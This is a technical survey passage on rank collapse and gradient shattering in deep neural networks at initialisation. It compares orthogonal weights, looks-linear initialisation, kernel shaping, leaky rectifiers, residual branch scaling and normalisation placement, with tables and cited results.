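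"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) examines networks with a single number as input and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, using the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative varied like Brownian motion, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, neighbouring values were almost unrelated. Balduzzi et al. argued that this undermines optimisation methods such as momentum, which rely on gradients being similar at nearby points.

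*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) has as its main theorem that, in a network with He weights, the gradient with respect to a neuron L layers from the output has the same variance at every depth and a correlation of 1/2^L between two inputs. In the proof, the gradient is expressed as a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is active, and zero otherwise. The products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are active for both.

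The theorem assumes that the two inputs are typical. Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs typical if each activates half the neurons in every layer and a quarter of the neurons are active for both, as expected if each neuron were active independently with probability one half for each input. Each layer then keeps half of the active paths for one input but only a quarter for both, which halves the correlation between their gradients.

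This is the factor 1 − θ/π from the calculation above, with θ fixed at 90 degrees. The two results use the same formula with different angles. If inputs stay at right angles in every layer, each factor is 1/2 and the product over L layers is 1/2^L. If the angles shrink, as they do in a plain ReLU network with He initialisation, the factors approach 1 and the product falls only as 1/L^3. The table compares the cases for two inputs that start at right angles in very wide networks with 32 layers.

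| Network | Neurons active for both inputs, layer 1 | Neurons active for both inputs, layer 32 | Cosine of backward errors at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle held at 90° | 25% | 25% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| He weights, no biases | 25% | 46% | 0.003 |
| Default weights and biases | 33% | 50% | 0.52 |

Balduzzi and colleagues measured these proportions in 100 fully connected networks with 100 neurons per layer. Without batch normalisation, the share of neurons active for both inputs rose with depth, which violates their assumption. With batch normalisation, it stayed at a quarter. By layer 50 of a plain network, almost every neuron was either active for all inputs or inactive for all of them, as the angle map predicts for a collapsed network.

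"The Shattered Gradients Problem" demonstrates shattering in networks that prevent rank collapse. The 24-layer network with white-noise gradients subtracted the mean from its activations, and the convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10 used batch normalisation. The exponential rate of 1/2^L therefore applies to normalised networks, even though normalisation is not a stated condition of the theorem.

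Other work on normalised networks reaches similar conclusions. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) analyses networks that rescale each ReLU output to mean 0 and variance 1, and concludes that any two inputs become nearly orthogonal after a few layers. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, with suitably normalised activation functions, the neural tangent kernel between two different inputs becomes exponentially small with depth relative to the kernel of an input with itself. The ratio therefore tends to 0 rather than 1/4.

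*Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) had already shown that the angle between the activations for any two inputs goes to zero in deep networks with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of each negative value. It contrasted this result with the analysis of shattered gradients, arguing that activations that no longer distinguish a network's inputs are a problem for any optimiser, whether or not it uses gradients.

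Plain networks with He initialisation have a mild form of both problems. Gradients at different inputs are aligned in the late layers because the activations have collapsed. They are nearly unrelated in the early layers because small differences in which neurons are active accumulate during backpropagation. At the first layer of a 32-layer network, the cosine similarity between these gradients is 0.003, which is still about ten million times larger than the value for inputs kept orthogonal.

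Both collapse and shattering can make the average gradient of a batch small. In a collapsed layer, the gradients share a direction and the label errors cancel. In a shattered layer, the gradients have unrelated directions, so the average over m inputs is shorter than a single gradient by a factor of about √m. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the second effect in convolutional networks without skip connections, where the average gradient of a batch shrank with depth relative to the variation between its images' gradients.

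## Networks with orthogonal weights or modified activation functions

Orthogonal weights show that depth and randomness are not enough to cause rank collapse. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ is the identity, so multiplying vectors by Q preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Orthonormalising the columns of a square Gaussian matrix gives a random orthogonal matrix.

### Linear networks

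A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in a linear network with orthogonal weights, every singular value of the product of the weight matrices is 1 at any depth. The activation matrix therefore has the same singular values as the input batch, and every measure of its rank is also unchanged.

Unlike orthogonal weights, Gaussian weights stretch some directions more than others at each layer. The squared singular values of a wide n × n Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n range from about 0 to 4.

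Matrices between the two extremes show how much unevenness a collapse requires. Dong (2025), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices*, takes a random orthogonal matrix with n + r rows and columns and keeps only an n × n block. A vector that passes through the block loses the part of its length that falls on the r missing rows. The Lyapunov exponents of a product of such blocks are

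γ_i = ½ [ ψ((n − i + 1)/2) − ψ((n − i + 1 + r)/2) ]

The approximation used for Gaussian weights gives a gap of about r/(2n(n + r)) between the first two Lyapunov exponents. The gap is zero when r = 0 and approaches the Gaussian value of 1/(2n) when r is much larger than n. At width 128, the ratio of the second singular value to the first takes about 256 layers to fall by a factor of e with Gaussian weights and 512 with r = 128. With r = 1, where only one row and column are missing, the ratio still collapses but takes about 33,000 layers to fall by the same factor.

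An orthogonal linear network satisfies dynamical isometry exactly, because all the singular values of its input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, equal 1. Backpropagation therefore carries errors to the first layer without shrinking them in any direction. In 2013 experiments by Saxe and colleagues, orthogonal linear networks trained on MNIST as quickly as networks that had first been pretrained layer by layer without labels.

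### Orthogonal weights with ReLU

Orthogonal weights do not prevent rank collapse in a ReLU network. Suppose each weight matrix is √2·Q, where Q is a uniformly random orthogonal matrix and the factor √2 compensates for the inactive neurons. Multiplying by this matrix preserves the angle between two activation vectors, but the ReLU still reduces it.

The average reduction in angle is the same as with Gaussian weights. The earlier derivation of the angle map relied on two facts about a neuron's weight vector. Its projection onto the plane of the two activation vectors points in a uniformly random direction, and the squared length of that projection averages 4/n. Both facts hold for a row of √2·Q, so the average dot product after the ReLU is the same at any width. In a wide layer the dot product hardly fluctuates, so the angle map is also the same.

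Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, proved that as the hidden widths of a many-layer network go to infinity, the values entering each layer's activation function have the same Gaussian distribution under orthogonal and Gaussian weights, with the same recursion from layer to layer. The theorem covers any activation function of bounded slope, including ReLU. Martens (2021), in *On the validity of kernel approximations for orthogonally-initialized neural networks*, showed that for a single layer the approximation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. That proof assumes a bounded activation function, so it does not apply to ReLU.

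At finite width, orthogonal weights slow the collapse. As in the Gaussian case, about n/2 neurons in each layer are active for two nearly aligned inputs, so here the layer acts on them through a block of about n/2 rows and columns of an orthogonal matrix. Dong's formula then gives a gap of 1/(2n) between the first two exponents, half the gap of 1/n for Gaussian weights. The finite-width term in the angle formula is also halved, which is equivalent to replacing n by 2n in that term. The table gives typical angles for two inputs that start at right angles.

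| Layers | Infinite width, either kind | Gaussian, width 128 | Orthogonal, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13° | 11° | 12° |
| 128 | 3.9° | 2.2° | 3.0° |
| 640 | 0.8° | 0.03° | 0.2° |

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) showed that ReLU also destroys dynamical isometry. With orthogonal weights, about half the singular values of a single layer's Jacobian are √2 and the rest are zero. Over many layers the nonzero ones spread out, although the mean square of all the singular values stays at 1. A random-matrix calculation at infinite width gives a largest singular value after 32 layers of about 9 with orthogonal weights and 13 with Gaussian weights.

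Since Gaussian and orthogonal weights give the same neural tangent kernel at infinite width, orthogonal weights should not speed up training at small learning rates. Huang, Du and Xu confirmed this in 2020 with a 5-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 and a 9-layer ReLU network on MNIST. Orthogonal weights did speed up learning at large learning rates or large depths, if the variances kept the activation function close to linear.

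### Tanh at the critical variance

Tanh is antisymmetric, so its activations can be negative and two inputs do not acquire a shared component. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, studied a class of bounded activation functions that includes tanh and sine. They found that one setting of the variances preserves differences between inputs to any depth in practice. For tanh, this is a weight variance of 1/n with no biases. At infinite width, the cosine between two inputs then converges to a value that depends on their initial cosine. This result requires the activation function's second derivative to be zero at the origin. Otherwise, the limit does not depend on the inputs.

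For tanh, the variance of the values entering layer l shrinks with depth as about 1/(2l). A typical value at layer 32 is therefore about 1/8 in size, where tanh differs from the identity function by only half a per cent. The deep layers are almost linear, so they preserve the differences between inputs.

This network does not have dynamical isometry, even with orthogonal weights. The slope of tanh is slightly below 1 away from zero, and these slopes multiply across layers, so the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian falls roughly as 1/L. However, training also depends on the neural tangent kernel, which Combette and colleagues proved is proportional to the matrix of output correlations in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth. It therefore still reflects which inputs are similar, whereas the kernel of a deep ReLU network with He initialisation has a cosine of 1/4 for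 every pair of different inputs.

Orthogonal weights matter more for tanh than for ReLU at finite width. *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (2023) measured the random variation of the kernel in 500 tanh networks with 10 layers of 50 neurons. The variation relative to the kernel's size grew linearly with depth under Gaussian weights but levelled off under orthogonal ones. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived layer-by-layer equations for this levelling off and solved them for tanh. A likely reason is that a deep tanh layer is nearly linear, so its Jacobian is close to an orthogonal matrix and adds little unevenness. A ReLU layer switches off half its neurons however small the signal is, so the unevenness keeps accumulating, by the exponent calculation above.

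### The looks-linear initialisation

A ReLU network can also start out exactly linear. The "looks linear" initialisation, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a remedy for shattered gradients, passes each value z through two ReLUs, one for z and one for −z. The next layer's weights for the second group are the negatives of those for the first, so the weight matrix has the form (W, −W) and

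W·max(0, z) − W·max(0, −z) = W·z

The even part of the ReLU, |z|/2, cancels between the two halves of each pair, so the network is linear at initialisation. If W is orthogonal, the whole network computes an orthogonal map. The two halves of the weight matrix receive different gradients, so the network becomes nonlinear once training separates them.

The activations are still non-negative, so the activation matrix loses some rank in the first layer. If the inputs are orthogonal, the vectors entering the ReLUs stay orthogonal at every layer, and the activations have a pairwise cosine of 1/π, or 0.32. For 128 inputs in a wide network, the participation ratio of the activations is about 9.2 at every depth. In an ordinary ReLU network with He initialisation, it also starts at 9.2 but falls to 1.05 by layer 32.

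This initialisation avoids both of the gradient problems from the previous section. Because the network is linear, the derivative of an output with respect to the values entering a layer is the same for every input. So the gradients of a weight matrix at two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 in every layer after the first, and they neither coincide nor become unrelated.

Balduzzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10, with 8 to 64 filters per layer in the plain ReLU version, and averaged ten models at each depth. In the looks-linear networks, each 3 × 3 filter bank had orthogonal weights at its centre and zeros elsewhere. These networks performed about as well as networks with skip connections. Ordinary ReLU networks, and networks with paired ReLUs but standard He weights, got steadily worse with depth. At 198 layers, the ordinary network was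 less accurate than a linear baseline, which reached 40 per cent.

The comparison shows that pairing the ReLUs is not enough without the mirrored, orthogonal weights. It does not show whether the mirrored signs or the orthogonality mattered more, because the He-initialised networks had neither. It also does not show whether the benefit came from preventing rank collapse or gradient shattering, since a network that is linear at initialisation avoids both.

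### Deep Kernel Shaping

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, keep the weights standard and change the activation function instead. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, replaces φ with

φ̂(x) = γ·[φ(αx + β) + δ]

The four constants scale and shift the function's input and output. They are the same in every layer that uses φ, but they depend on the depth and structure of the whole network. Adjusting the weights and biases could produce the same changes, so the set of functions that the network can represent stays the same.

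The constants control the network's C map, the function that turns the cosine between two inputs into the cosine between their outputs. A C map is degenerate if it sends nearly all cosines to about the same value. Martens and colleagues proved that a C map's value at 0 and its slope at 1 limit how far it can be from the identity.

ReLU with He weights shows why the C map's value at 0 and its slope at 1 must both be controlled. The map sends 0 to 0.32, so perpendicular inputs converge. Subtracting the average activation from every neuron, through the choice of δ, returns this value to 0, but after rescaling, the slope at 1 rises from 1 to 1/(1 − 1/π), or 1.47. While two inputs are close, the squared distance between them then grows by that factor in each layer, which compounds to about 200,000 over 32 layers, so nearby inputs become unrelated.

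Lowering the slope of the C map makes each layer nearly linear. A C map can be written as a power series in the cosine, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. Suppose each layer's C map is 0 at 0, and the slope at 1 for a stack of 32 layers is at most 1.5. Each layer's slope at 1 can then be at most 1.5 to the power 1/32, or 1.013, so the non-linear terms in the series carry at most 1.3 per cent of the layer's squared output. With 100 layers the limit is 0.4 per cent.

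Martens and colleagues treat excessive linearity as a separate cause of training failure, because the weights of a nearly linear network would have to move far from their starting values before it behaved non-linearly. Their method therefore also keeps the activation functions from being too linear.

In 2021 experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Deep Kernel Shaping allowed networks with skip connections but no normalisation layers to train about as fast as standard residual networks under stochastic gradient descent. Shaped networks with neither component needed a stronger optimiser to match that speed, such as K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss. Without shaping, K-FAC was slower, even when combined with earlier initialisation methods. The shaped networks generalised slightly worse than the standard ones.

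### Leaky rectifiers

A leaky ReLU with slope a, between 0 and 1, turns a negative value z into az. It equals ((1 + a)/2)·z + ((1 − a)/2)·|z|, so the slope sets how much of the even part |z| remains. Repeating the angle calculation for this function, with weights of variance 2/((1 + a²)n) to preserve length, gives

cos θ_{l+1} = cos θ_l + k·(sin θ_l − θ_l cos θ_l)/π, where k = (1 − a)²/(1 + a²)

For k = 1 this is the ReLU map, and for k = 0 the angle does not change. When k is small, L leaky layers reduce the angle about as much as kL ordinary ReLU layers. The factor k is also twice the share of a layer's squared output that comes from |z|, so reducing collapse makes each layer proportionally less non-linear. The table shows the result for inputs at right angles after 100 very wide layers.

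| Slope a | k | Share of squared output from \|z\| | Angle after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 50% | 5° |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 20° |
| 0.8 | 0.024 | 1.2% | 62° |
| 0.9 | 0.0055 | 0.3% | 81° |

The slopes of 0.01 or so that are common in practice make almost no difference, since k is then 0.98.

To keep the final angle fixed as the depth L grows, kL must stay constant, so the slope a must approach 1. Setting a = 1 − c/√L for a constant c works, because kL then tends to c²/2. Jakub and Nica credit Li and colleagues (2022) with showing that a depth-dependent leak can preserve a non-trivial angle. The angle also stays non-trivial when depth and width grow in proportion. A nearly linear Gaussian layer of width n lowers ln sin²θ by about 1/n on average, so the total loss from finite width stays fixed at about L/n. The random changes in each layer also add up, so the final angle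 differs from one network to another.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, adapted this idea for training by tailoring rectifiers to the network. They did so because Deep Kernel Shaping is not fully compatible with ReLU and overfits much more than residual networks on ImageNet. Without skip connections or normalisation, networks with tailored rectifiers reached validation accuracies competitive with residual networks of the same width and depth. They were also significantly more accurate than networks initialised on the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases, whose accuracy fell with depth. The accuracy of the tailored networks did not fall with depth, so starting close to linear did not prevent them from learning.

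## Networks with skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the weights. The bypass preserves every direction, but in a random network with a fixed weighting between the two paths, it slows rank collapse without preventing it.

### The linear residual network

In the simplest case the layers are linear, and each one adds a random change to its input:

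H_l = H_{l−1} + b·W_l H_{l−1} = (I + b·W_l) H_{l−1}

The weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, and b is the scale of the residual branch, the path through the weights. Daneshmand and colleagues write each factor as I + γW with weights of variance 1, so their γ equals b/√n.

By their Lemma 3, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, the product of these factors still approaches rank one after rescaling. For Gaussian weights this holds as depth goes to infinity, but for uniform weights the lemma proves it only along some increasing sequence of depths.

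Daneshmand and colleagues again check the two conditions of Bougerol's theorem, that the set of possible factors is contracting and strongly irreducible. Gaussian weights meet both, as in a plain network. Uniform weights are bounded, so when γ is small no single factor comes close to rank one. They therefore group the layers into blocks of random length and apply the theorem to the product of each block.

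A block can consist of many factors that all stretch the first axis by 1 + γ and leave the other axes alone. As the block gets longer, its rescaled product approaches rank one, so the set is contracting. A single factor can also move any vector v to any point in a small cube around v. No finite collection of proper subspaces covers such a cube, so the set is strongly irreducible. The theorem applies to blocks, so it describes the product only at the depths where blocks end. This restriction probably comes from the method of proof, because in simulations the rank fell steadily with depth.

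### How much the skip slows the collapse

The lemma gives no rate, but the volume argument for plain linear networks also works here. A layer maps a unit vector u to a vector of squared length 1 + 2b·(u·Wu) + b²|Wu|². For small b, the logarithm of this has a mean of about b²(1 − 2/n). The same expansion for k perpendicular vectors gives an average change in the logarithm of their squared volume of b²(k − k(k + 1)/n). Subtracting the result for k − 1 and halving gives the Lyapunov exponents

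γ_k ≈ (b²/2)(1 − 2k/n)

The gap between neighbouring exponents is b²/n. *Isotropic Brownian motions over complex fields as a solvable model* (Ipsen and Schomerus, 2016) gives the same even spacing for products of many random factors close to the identity. *May-Wigner transition in large random dynamical systems* (Ipsen, 2017) describes how this spacing arises for real matrices. The logarithms of the singular values move randomly and repel one another. Once they are far apart, the repulsion becomes constant, so they separate at steady rates.

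When b is not small, the skip has less effect than this formula suggests. In a plain linear layer, the squared length of a unit vector has a relative variance of 2/n. In a residual layer it averages 1 + b², with a relative variance of 2c/n, where

c = 1 − 1/(1 + b²)²

In a wide network, the same factor c multiplies both the 1/(2n) gap between the first two exponents and the 1/n terms in the recursion for the participation ratio. By both measures, L residual layers collapse the batch about as much as cL plain layers. The participation ratio of orthonormal inputs is about n/(1 + cL) when cL is much smaller than n. The table shows the results at width 128 for orthogonal inputs.

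| Branch scale b | c | Participation ratio, 32 layers | Typical angle, 32 layers | Typical angle, 640 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skip | 1 | 3.9 | 62° | 5° |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 66° | 9° |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 10 | 73° | 24° |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 79 | 86° | 72° |
| 1/√L | about 2/L | 44 | 83° | 83° |

With b = 1, the skip reduces the collapse per layer by only a quarter. A smaller fixed b delays collapse to depths of order n/b². At b = 0.1 and width 128, the ratio of the second singular value to the first takes about 13,000 layers to fall by a factor of e, compared with 256 layers without a skip.

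Scaling the branch by 1/√L avoids the collapse, because the total gap between the first two exponents is then about 1/n at any depth. The participation ratio stays near n/3. A random-matrix calculation at infinite width gives a largest singular value about 21 times the smallest, also at any depth. Daneshmand and colleagues cite work that reduces the branch further, to order 1/L, which is a smaller scale than is needed to prevent the collapse. Branches of scale b together change the signal by a relative amount of about b√L, so at b = 1/L a deep linear network is close to the identity.

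The scale 1/√L also limits the growth of the activations. Their mean squared length grows by a factor of 1 + b² per layer. At b = 1, this gives a total factor of about 4 × 10⁹ over 32 layers, while at b = 1/√L the total factor is less than e. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) finds that, among scales of the form L^(−a), a = 1/2 is the smallest power that stops the output from exploding.

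Shrinking the skip path instead promotes rank collapse. If every layer multiplies its skip by a constant below 1, each layer's direct contribution decays exponentially over the layers that follow, and the network behaves like one without skips. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, collapsed the token representations of small transformers this way during training, and the rank recovered once they restored the skip.

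### Two kinds of rank in nonlinear networks

Representation rank is the rank of the matrix of activations across different inputs. Jacobian rank is the rank of the input-output Jacobian at one input. It describes how many directions of a small change to the input survive, and how many directions of the error signal reach the first layer. In a linear network, the matrix that acts on the activations is also the input-output Jacobian, so one calculation covers both ranks. In a nonlinear network, the two ranks can be very different.

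Everett measures both in residual networks at initialisation, mostly using the effective rank divided by the width. The standard block in these experiments has the form

h_l = h_{l−1} + b·W₂ φ(W₁ h_{l−1})

with a normalisation step added in one of several places. The feedforward part of a transformer has this structure.

The network's Jacobian is the product of the factors I + b·J_l, where J_l is the derivative of block l's branch. Everett defines the branch-to-skip ratio r_l as the Frobenius norm of b·J_l (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that of I. For a ReLU block with weights of variance 1/n and no normalisation, r_l is b/√2 because half the neurons are inactive.

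Skip connections preserve Jacobian rank by adding the identity, which restores directions that the blocks have nearly removed. In a 48-block network of width 256 with each skip spanning four blocks, the effective rank fell through every group of four blocks and rose again where the skip rejoined. Each skip restored almost all of the lost rank at b = 1/√L but only part of it at b = 1, where the rank declined with depth.

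### Normalisation before or after the addition

The position of the normalisation step determines how the branch-to-skip ratio changes with depth. Everett's networks mostly use RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its entries. Pre-Norm blocks apply it only to the input of the branch, while Post-Norm blocks apply it to the sum of branch and skip.

In a Pre-Norm network, each branch adds a vector of roughly fixed size to a signal that keeps growing. At b = 1 the mean square of the entries of h_l is about 1 + l/2, so r_l² is about 1/(l + 1) and later blocks change the signal less. Post-Norm resets the signal to the same size after every block, so r_l² stays at 1/2. The ratio is also constant without normalisation, because a ReLU block's derivative does not depend on the size of its input.

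The sum of r_l² over all blocks determines how far the Jacobian is from the identity. This sum is L/2 for Post-Norm and about ln L for Pre-Norm. At 384 blocks, its square root is 13.9 for Post-Norm and 2.4 for Pre-Norm. Everett measured the accumulated branches at 14 and 2.4 times the size of the skip.

In Post-Norm networks the Jacobian's effective rank fell towards zero with depth, at the same rate as without normalisation. In Pre-Norm networks it levelled off and stayed above a fifth of the width at every depth and weight scale in the main comparison. The levelling off is really a very slow decline, because ln L keeps growing with the depth L. By the linear formula, the gap between the first two exponents adds up to only about (ln L)/n in a Pre-Norm network, so no practical depth would reduce its Jacobian to a single direction.

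The derivative of the normalisation step removes one direction from the gradient, which could have caused the Post-Norm collapse. Everett tested this by replacing RMSNorm with a version that rescales identically but whose derivative removes no direction. The effective rank changed by at most 0.4 per cent of the width.

Everett also found that, for both placements, Jacobian rank depends on b and L almost entirely through b√L, so setting b = 1/√L makes the initial rank nearly independent of depth. This can be explained by treating the Jacobian as a sum over paths that take either the branch or the skip at each block. About L^k/k! paths pass through exactly k branches, each with a weight proportional to b^k. Because the paths' contributions point in nearly unrelated directions, their sum grows like the square root of their number, so its size scales as (b√L)^k/√(k!). This argument does not predict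 the shape of the rank curve, which Everett measured.

These networks' initial Jacobian rank also predicted which of them could learn CIFAR-10.

### Angles between inputs in residual ReLU networks

The angle map for ReLU layers gives the effect of the same choices on the representations. In a very wide network, the output of the two-matrix branch is uncorrelated with the skip, so the cosine between two inputs after a block is a weighted average of their cosine before the block and the cosine a plain ReLU layer would produce. The weight on the plain layer's cosine is the branch's share of the squared length.

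At b = 1 this share is 1/3 in every Post-Norm block and 1/(l + 2) in Pre-Norm block l. Over 512 blocks, the shares add up to the equivalent of about 171 plain layers for Post-Norm and about 5.3 for Pre-Norm. At b = 1/√L without normalisation, the total is about half a plain layer at any depth. The table gives the angles for two inputs that start at right angles, in the infinite-width limit.

| Blocks or layers | Plain ReLU | Post-Norm, b = 1 | Pre-Norm, b = 1 | No normalisation, b = 1/√L |
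|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13° | 30° | 59° | 82° |
| 512 | 1° | 3° | 45° | 82° |

*Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) studies a ReLU network whose residual branches are scaled by 1/√L, where L is the depth, and notes that this scale also keeps gradient norms stable at large depth. *Stable ResNet* (2020) proves that, with suitable depth-dependent scales, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU residual network stays expressive enough at infinite depth to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

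### The mean spike

The second weight matrix in the block prevents a shared component of the ReLU outputs, along which all neurons are equally active, from building up on the skip path. The skip alone cannot do this. Without the second matrix, the block is h + φ(Wh), with Pre-Norm on the branch input, and it adds the shared component directly to the skip path in every block.

Everett calls the result a mean spike. Let m_l be the output of branch l averaged over the inputs. In a deep network the signal is already nearly the same for every input, so neuron i of the branch outputs about φ(g_i), where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The mean outputs of two different layers come from independent weights, so the cosine between them is

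E[φ(g)]² / E[φ(g)²] = (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π

or about 0.318, and Everett measured 0.320. The value is the same for neighbouring blocks and for blocks hundreds of layers apart, because the shared direction does not depend on any layer's weights. The part of the mean along this direction grows in proportion to depth. The parts that depend on the weights add up like a random walk, so they grow only as the square root of depth.

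Everett measured the effective rank of the representations at four widths between 128 and 1,024. At layer 32 it was between 22 and 30 per cent of the width. By layer 128 it had fallen to between 4.0 and 4.7 per cent at every width, and by layer 512 to 1.5 per cent or less. Narrow layers therefore do not cause this collapse, although they do cause the one in linear networks.

A second matrix prevents the branch means of different blocks from aligning, because each block's W₂ maps the shared direction to a new random direction. In the two-matrix networks, the average cosine between these means was 0.002. The effect depends on having a random matrix between the activation function and the skip path. The block in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* has only one matrix, but applies it after the ReLU, so the means should not align there either.

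With two matrices, the effective rank after 512 blocks stayed near half the width, but the stable rank was only about 1.4 because the largest singular value still accounted for 70 per cent of the total squared size of the activations. This agrees with the table above, where the cosine between two inputs after 512 Pre-Norm blocks is about 0.71. The second matrix preserves a long tail of smaller directions, but most of the signal is still common to all inputs. With one matrix, the largest singular value accounted for essentially all of the total squared size.

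Normalisation removes the spike only if it subtracts the mean after the activation function. LayerNorm, which subtracts the average over a vector's entries as well as rescaling, slowed the collapse when Everett placed it before the branch. After 512 blocks the effective rank was 7.8 per cent of the width, compared with 0.9 per cent for RMSNorm. The collapse continued because the ReLU creates a new positive mean after the normalisation. Subtracting the mean after the activation function kept the effective rank at about 75 per cent of the width. Networks with tanh did not form a spike, because tanh leaves no mean to subtract.

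The gradients have no matching spike. In the backward pass, each block's contribution passes through that block's own transposed weights, so different blocks' contributions share no direction at initialisation. Everett found that the matrix of backward signals for different inputs kept a high rank even when the representations had collapsed.

The second matrix also lets the branch's hidden layer be wider than the skip path, which raises the rank of the branch's derivative. A ReLU switches off about half of the hidden neurons, so the derivative can have full rank only if the hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as the skip path. With exactly twice as many, the smallest singular values of the part that remains after the ReLU are close to zero. Transformers usually have four times as many.

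### Rank against composition

A weak branch preserves rank because it changes the signal little. When b is small, paths through few blocks have most of the weight in the sum over paths. In a Pre-Norm network with 48 blocks and b = 1, paths through three blocks contributed more to the Jacobian than paths of any other length. At b = 1/√L, the path that skips every block contributed most. Such a network acts more like a sum of shallow networks than like one deep network. Everett describes architecture design as a trade-off between this behaviour and rank collapse.

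Pre-Norm networks move towards the shallow end as they get deeper, even at b = 1, because their branch-to-skip ratio falls. This may help to explain why the later layers of trained language models often contribute little. However, similar activations in neighbouring layers are weak evidence that a network wastes its depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared activations across layers in 16 trained language models to estimate how many distinct states the signal passes through. In the models with 7 billion parameters or more, which had 32 to 64 layers, the estimate was between 1.15 and 2.30. But it would stay below 2 even if every layer added something completely unrelated to what the others added, because each state contains the sum of all earlier changes.

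Many large models keep b = 1, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Everett takes this as a sign that a weaker branch has practical costs, perhaps because layers then learn less well to build on one another. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments measured rank at initialisation and not how well layers work together after training. Everett also cites a 2024 result that points the other way, in which Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues found that transformers learned to combine steps instead of memorising answers when their initial weights were smaller, and their branches therefore weaker.

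Deep networks can rarely leave b at 1 without normalisation, because the activations grow too fast. A two-matrix ReLU block multiplies the squared length by about 1.5, and Everett found that the logarithm of the length grows twice as fast with a one-matrix block. Gowda and Mittal trained several kinds of residual network on synthetic tasks. At 32 layers or more, those that used ReLU after the addition and did not scale the branch tended to fail because the loss diverged numerically, not because they gradually lost rank.

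## Networks with batch normalisation

Skip connections slow rank collapse, and batch normalisation can stop it. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, networks with batch normalisation kept a high rank at every depth up to 32 layers. Linear networks with batch normalisation provably avoid rank collapse at any depth, under assumptions set out below. However, gradients grow exponentially with depth in most such networks.

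A batch-normalised layer divides each neuron's values over the batch by their standard deviation, usually after subtracting their mean. This gives every row of the activation matrix the same length. Rescaling rows cannot raise the exact rank, but it enlarges weak directions relative to strong ones. A neuron's values are small when its weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the dominant direction of the activations. Much of what the neuron receives then comes from weaker directions, and normalisation enlarges its row.

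The size of the effect can be calculated for a batch of two inputs in a very wide linear network with Gaussian weights and normalisation that does not subtract the mean. The activations occupy two perpendicular directions, with shares p₁ and p₂ of the total squared size. Before normalisation, the row of a neuron's activations across the batch has squared length p₁w₁² + p₂w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. After normalisation, the first direction's share is the average of p₁w₁²/(p₁w₁² + p₂w₂²), which equals √p₁/(√p₁ + √p₂). Each layer therefore replaces the ratio p₁/p₂ by its square root.

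For two inputs of equal length that start 1 degree apart, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller is about 13,000. Over the next four layers, the ratio falls to 115, 10.7, 3.3 and 1.8, and the angle grows to 11, 34, 58 and 73 degrees. Without normalisation, the angle would stay at 1 degree. The shares take longer to even out in larger batches, because when m directions have nearly equal shares, each layer multiplies the remaining differences by m/(m + 2) on average.

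### A participation ratio of order √n

Daneshmand and colleagues proved in 2020 that this effect prevents collapse in a linear network of finite width. Their network has a skip connection in each layer:

H_{l+1} = BN(H_l + b·W_l H_l)

BN rescales each row to a mean square of 1 without subtracting its mean, and b is the scale of the residual branch for weights of variance 1/n. As depth goes to infinity, the participation ratio averaged over all layers is at least

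√((1 − α)n)

where α is a constant below 1, explained in the proof. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The input batch has full rank n.
- The weights are independent, with a bounded distribution that is symmetric about zero. Uniform weights qualify, but Gaussian weights do not.
- The branch scale b is small. One step of the proof needs b to be at most about 1/(8√n), or 0.01 at width 128.
- The activation matrices have a unique stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution that passing through one more random layer leaves unchanged.
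- For the bound to grow as √n, α must not rise towards 1 as the width grows.

Normalisation makes every diagonal entry of M = HHᵀ/m equal to 1, so the trace of M is always n. The participation ratio is then n²/F, where F is the sum of the squared entries of M. The proof must show that F stays well below its maximum of n².

Each activation matrix depends only on the previous one and on fresh random weights, so the sequence is a Markov chain. If its stationary distribution is unique, averages over many layers equal averages under that distribution.

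The symmetry of the weights then rules out activations of rank one. Reversing the sign of one neuron's row gives an equally likely activation matrix, so every off-diagonal entry of M averages to zero. If the activations had rank one, every entry of M would be +1 or −1. A weak residual branch changes such an entry by less than one half before normalisation, so the entry would never change sign, and its average over depth would be +1 or −1 instead of zero.

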